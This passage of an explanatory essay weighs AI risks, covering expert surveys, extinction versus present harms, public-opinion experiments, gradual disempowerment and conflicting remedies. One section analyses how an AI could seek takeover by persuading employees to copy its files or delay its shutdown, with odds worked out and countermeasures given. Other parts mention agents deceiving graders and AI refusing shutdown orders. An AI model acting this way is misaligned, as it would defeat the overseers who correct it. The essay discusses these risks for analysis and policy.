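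The 17% figure for AI pursuing its own goals is therefore not an estimate of the chance of a takeover. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments that used a much higher threshold, such as 800 million deaths, produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

All these figures are opinions. Saeri and colleagues point out that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that experts may worry most about their own field. The baseline was also unclear, and one participant asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm beyond what would have happened without AI. The choice matters a lot for inequality, which would exist anyway.

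Experts also chose the three risks that concerned them most from all 24, which avoids the problem of experts rating only their own fields. Weapons and cyberattacks were among the choices of 26.8%, the centralisation of power 23.5%, disinformation 22.1% and the loss of a shared reality 21.6%. Experts on AI risk evidently don't regard social harms as minor compared with the more dramatic ones.

### Which danger should come first

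People who put extinction first often argue from expected deaths. A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, not counting the people who would never be born. A 10% chance of killing a million people amounts to 100,000, which is 800 times fewer. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to such critics, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be to be safely ignored.

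This is a good reason to study the danger, but deciding where to spend money also requires knowing how much the money would achieve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme could reduce either the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.999% or the chance of the smaller disaster from 10% to 9%. The first would prevent 80,000 expected deaths and the second 10,000, so working to prevent extinction would still be the better choice. But nobody can measure a reduction as small as the first, and if the programme achieved less than an eighth of it, the money would do more good against the smaller disaster.

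People who put present harms first say these harms are certain and that we know how to reduce them. This is true of some, such as voice-cloning fraud, which banks can fight by checking requests through another channel. It is much less true of inequality, which the experts still gave an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe after cost-effective safeguards. Present harms also may not grow into the larger ones people fear. And the dispute isn't simply about extinction versus recoverable harm, because a permanent tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe.

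Others reject the choice between worrying about social harms and worrying about losing control of AI. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that concern about one usually supports concern about the other. The two dangers share some causes. Training that rewards approval can produce an assistant that flatters its users or an agent that deceives its graders. Competition gives companies a reason to release systems before fixing their flaws, whether those are a political slant or a tendency to cheat. Laws that made companies report incidents and let independent inspectors publish their findings would help with both dangers.

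However, a guaranteed income and a method for detecting when an AI system deceives its developers would address separate problems. Governments have limited time and money, so they still have to choose between some of these measures. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the expert study, recommends competition policy and labour protections alongside technical safeguards, because changes to AI models alone may not solve problems that arise from the structure of the economy.

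### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested critics' frequent claim that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms that AI is already doing. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated the different risks.

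The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The only sign of a reduction came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment found no such effect. People thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

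This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people forget about misinformation or lost jobs. But the critics are also concerned about what legislators work on and what foundations fund. Although readers can worry about both kinds of risk at once, a parliamentary committee that spends a month on extinction has a month less for employment law. The experiments also measured opinions right after people had read the headlines, so they can't show the effect of hearing such warnings for years. In a University of Zurich press release, Gilardi concluded that public debate should not be "either-or".

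Campaigners who warn about extinction may also need to talk about nearer harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't see how the danger relates to their own lives. In the paper's research, which included testing messages on 1,063 people, concern rose more readily over jobs, relationships and mental health. A campaign about jobs could build support for regulating AI companies, but the resulting regulation might not cover systems that escape their developers' control.

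### Persuasion as a route to takeover

An AI system could gain power without robots or weapons if it could get people to act for it. Christiano's lectures include politics and persuasion among the advantages AI might have in a takeover, along with hacking, drones and new weapons. In typed conversations, chatbots already change minds more than expert debaters do, although most of the effect wears off within months. An AI system seeking control might not need a lasting effect, because it might need only one engineer to copy a file or one official to delay a shutdown.

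Suppose that a system contacted 200 employees, each of whom had a 2% chance of agreeing to help. If their decisions were independent, the chance that at least one would agree is:

$$1 - 0.98^{200} \approx 98\%$$

But nearly all the others would refuse, and if each of them had even a 5% chance of reporting the attempt, somebody almost certainly would. The system would have to predict who was likely to agree, or make a request that didn't look suspicious. This is a reason for companies to require several people to approve any dangerous action and to make reporting easy.

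People have sometimes taken an AI system's side without the system planning anything. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He said he had found it a lawyer, and Google eventually dismissed him. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, and users who were attached to it protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Both cases show how attachment could make it harder to withdraw a system, though neither came close to a loss of control.

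Early writers on AI persuasion warned that it could be dangerous even if no AI system sought power. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that people might use persuasive AI to spread their ideologies until public reasoning became too poor to handle the risks of more advanced AI. Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, suggested in 2021 that persuasive AI could arrive early, because it is profitable and companies can quickly measure whether it works. She was unsure whether to treat it as a separate danger or as part of the general problem of controlling AI.

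A misinformed public could fail to control AI. If an employee leaked a genuine recording of a dangerous test, the company could call it a deepfake. Costly safety rules might need years of public support, and a divided country might reverse them at every election. Somebody has already tried to influence AI policy covertly, using fake accounts to oppose American controls on chip exports. Rich AI companies can also lobby openly.

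Social harms could also make people more likely to keep control of AI, because those who had lost their jobs to it might demand strict limits. Which effect would be stronger probably depends on whether people blamed AI companies or one another for their problems. No study has measured how much a loss of trust or a rise in inequality would change the chance of losing control of AI.

### Gradual disempowerment

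In January 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described "gradual disempowerment", a danger that lies between the two kinds. In their account, humanity loses control permanently, but no AI system has to plan a takeover or suddenly become far more capable. As in the intelligence curse, people lose influence because institutions stop needing them.

Kulveit and colleagues extend that argument to culture, because a song or an idea has so far spread only if people repeated it. They also give competition a large role. Even company owners who preferred human managers would feel pressure to replace them with AI, because they might otherwise lose business to a cheaper, faster competitor that had. A government might let AI draft its laws because rival countries were doing so, until no official understood the laws well enough to object.

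Losses in one area would make losses in the others harder to resist. Voters might try to use the state to protect their wages, for example, but the state would depend on taxes from automated companies, and AI would produce most of what voters read. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually lose the ability to meet even their basic needs. Saeri and colleagues cite this argument when discussing why the experts expected the centralisation of power to persist even with safeguards.

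The main objection is that people with obedient AI would see this coming and use it to prevent the harm. Each voter could have an adviser as capable as any company's, and could ask it which policies would protect their influence. But good advice doesn't solve coordination problems. Countries in an arms race often know they would all be better off if they all stopped, but they continue because none trusts the others to stop.

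Critics also doubt that humanity as a whole would lose control if AI systems continued to obey their owners. Shareholders would still own the companies, so a small group would remain in charge and the result would be extreme inequality. This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but people who owned nothing would still lose it. Owners could also lose control in practice if competition forced them to approve whatever their AI systems recommended.

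The argument is also hard to test, since people have always delegated decisions to others, such as civil servants and fund managers, without losing control for good. It would gain support if organisations that used AI heavily became steadily less responsive to voters, workers and customers than similar organisations that didn't. A falling share of income for workers fits the argument but has many other possible causes.

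### When remedies conflict

Some measures against loss of control would make social harms worse. Restricting powerful AI to a few trusted actors makes it harder to misuse or lose control of, but also concentrates power. This is the best-known conflict, and Hendrycks and colleagues left it unresolved. Publishing a model's weights spreads power more widely, but nobody can recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

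The experts in the Delphi study faced the same difficulty. They gave developers of general-purpose AI much of the responsibility for preventing harm, and many favoured central controls over leaving the problem to users. But one expert described the centralisation of power as a stubborn problem because the organisations that develop AI are also best placed to profit from it. Making these companies responsible for everyone's safety could give them even more influence unless outsiders could check their work and overrule them.

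Protecting AI models from theft creates a similar problem. According to Zvi's summary, Christiano wants to pause improvements to the most advanced AI until security and safety methods are ready. He worries that thieves would steal a powerful system that a company held back, so companies would have to guard their models and methods much more closely. But the same secrecy could hide a political slant or an unsafe test result from the public. Companies could reduce this conflict by letting inspectors examine a model on site and publish their findings, without letting anyone copy the model.

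A more basic conflict is over how obedient AI should be. An AI system that always followed its operators' instructions would be easier to correct and shut down, but it would also help those operators seize power if told to. Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought warned in 2025 that a small group could use loyal AI systems to stage a coup. Developers could train AI to refuse illegal orders, but a system that judged for itself which orders were legitimate might also refuse a legitimate order to shut down. One compromise would be a system that could decline to help but would never resist correction.

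Restricting exports of advanced chips might stop reckless actors from getting dangerous systems, but it could also widen inequality between countries, because poor countries would get less of the benefit from AI. Enforcing a worldwide pause would require governments to monitor who was training large models. This need not mean monitoring ordinary people, because training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of chips in large data centres, and inspectors can count the chips without reading anyone's messages. If developers found ways to train dangerous models on ordinary computers, enforcement would have to become much more intrusive.

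Conversely, measures against inequality could make AI harder to control. Public ownership of shares in AI companies would protect people who lost their wages, but it would also give every citizen a financial interest in the companies' growth. Voters would then receive a smaller dividend if the government slowed AI down. Paying the dividend from a fund that owned shares in every industry would weaken their incentive to oppose a slowdown, but the incentive would remain strong if AI companies came to earn most of the profits.
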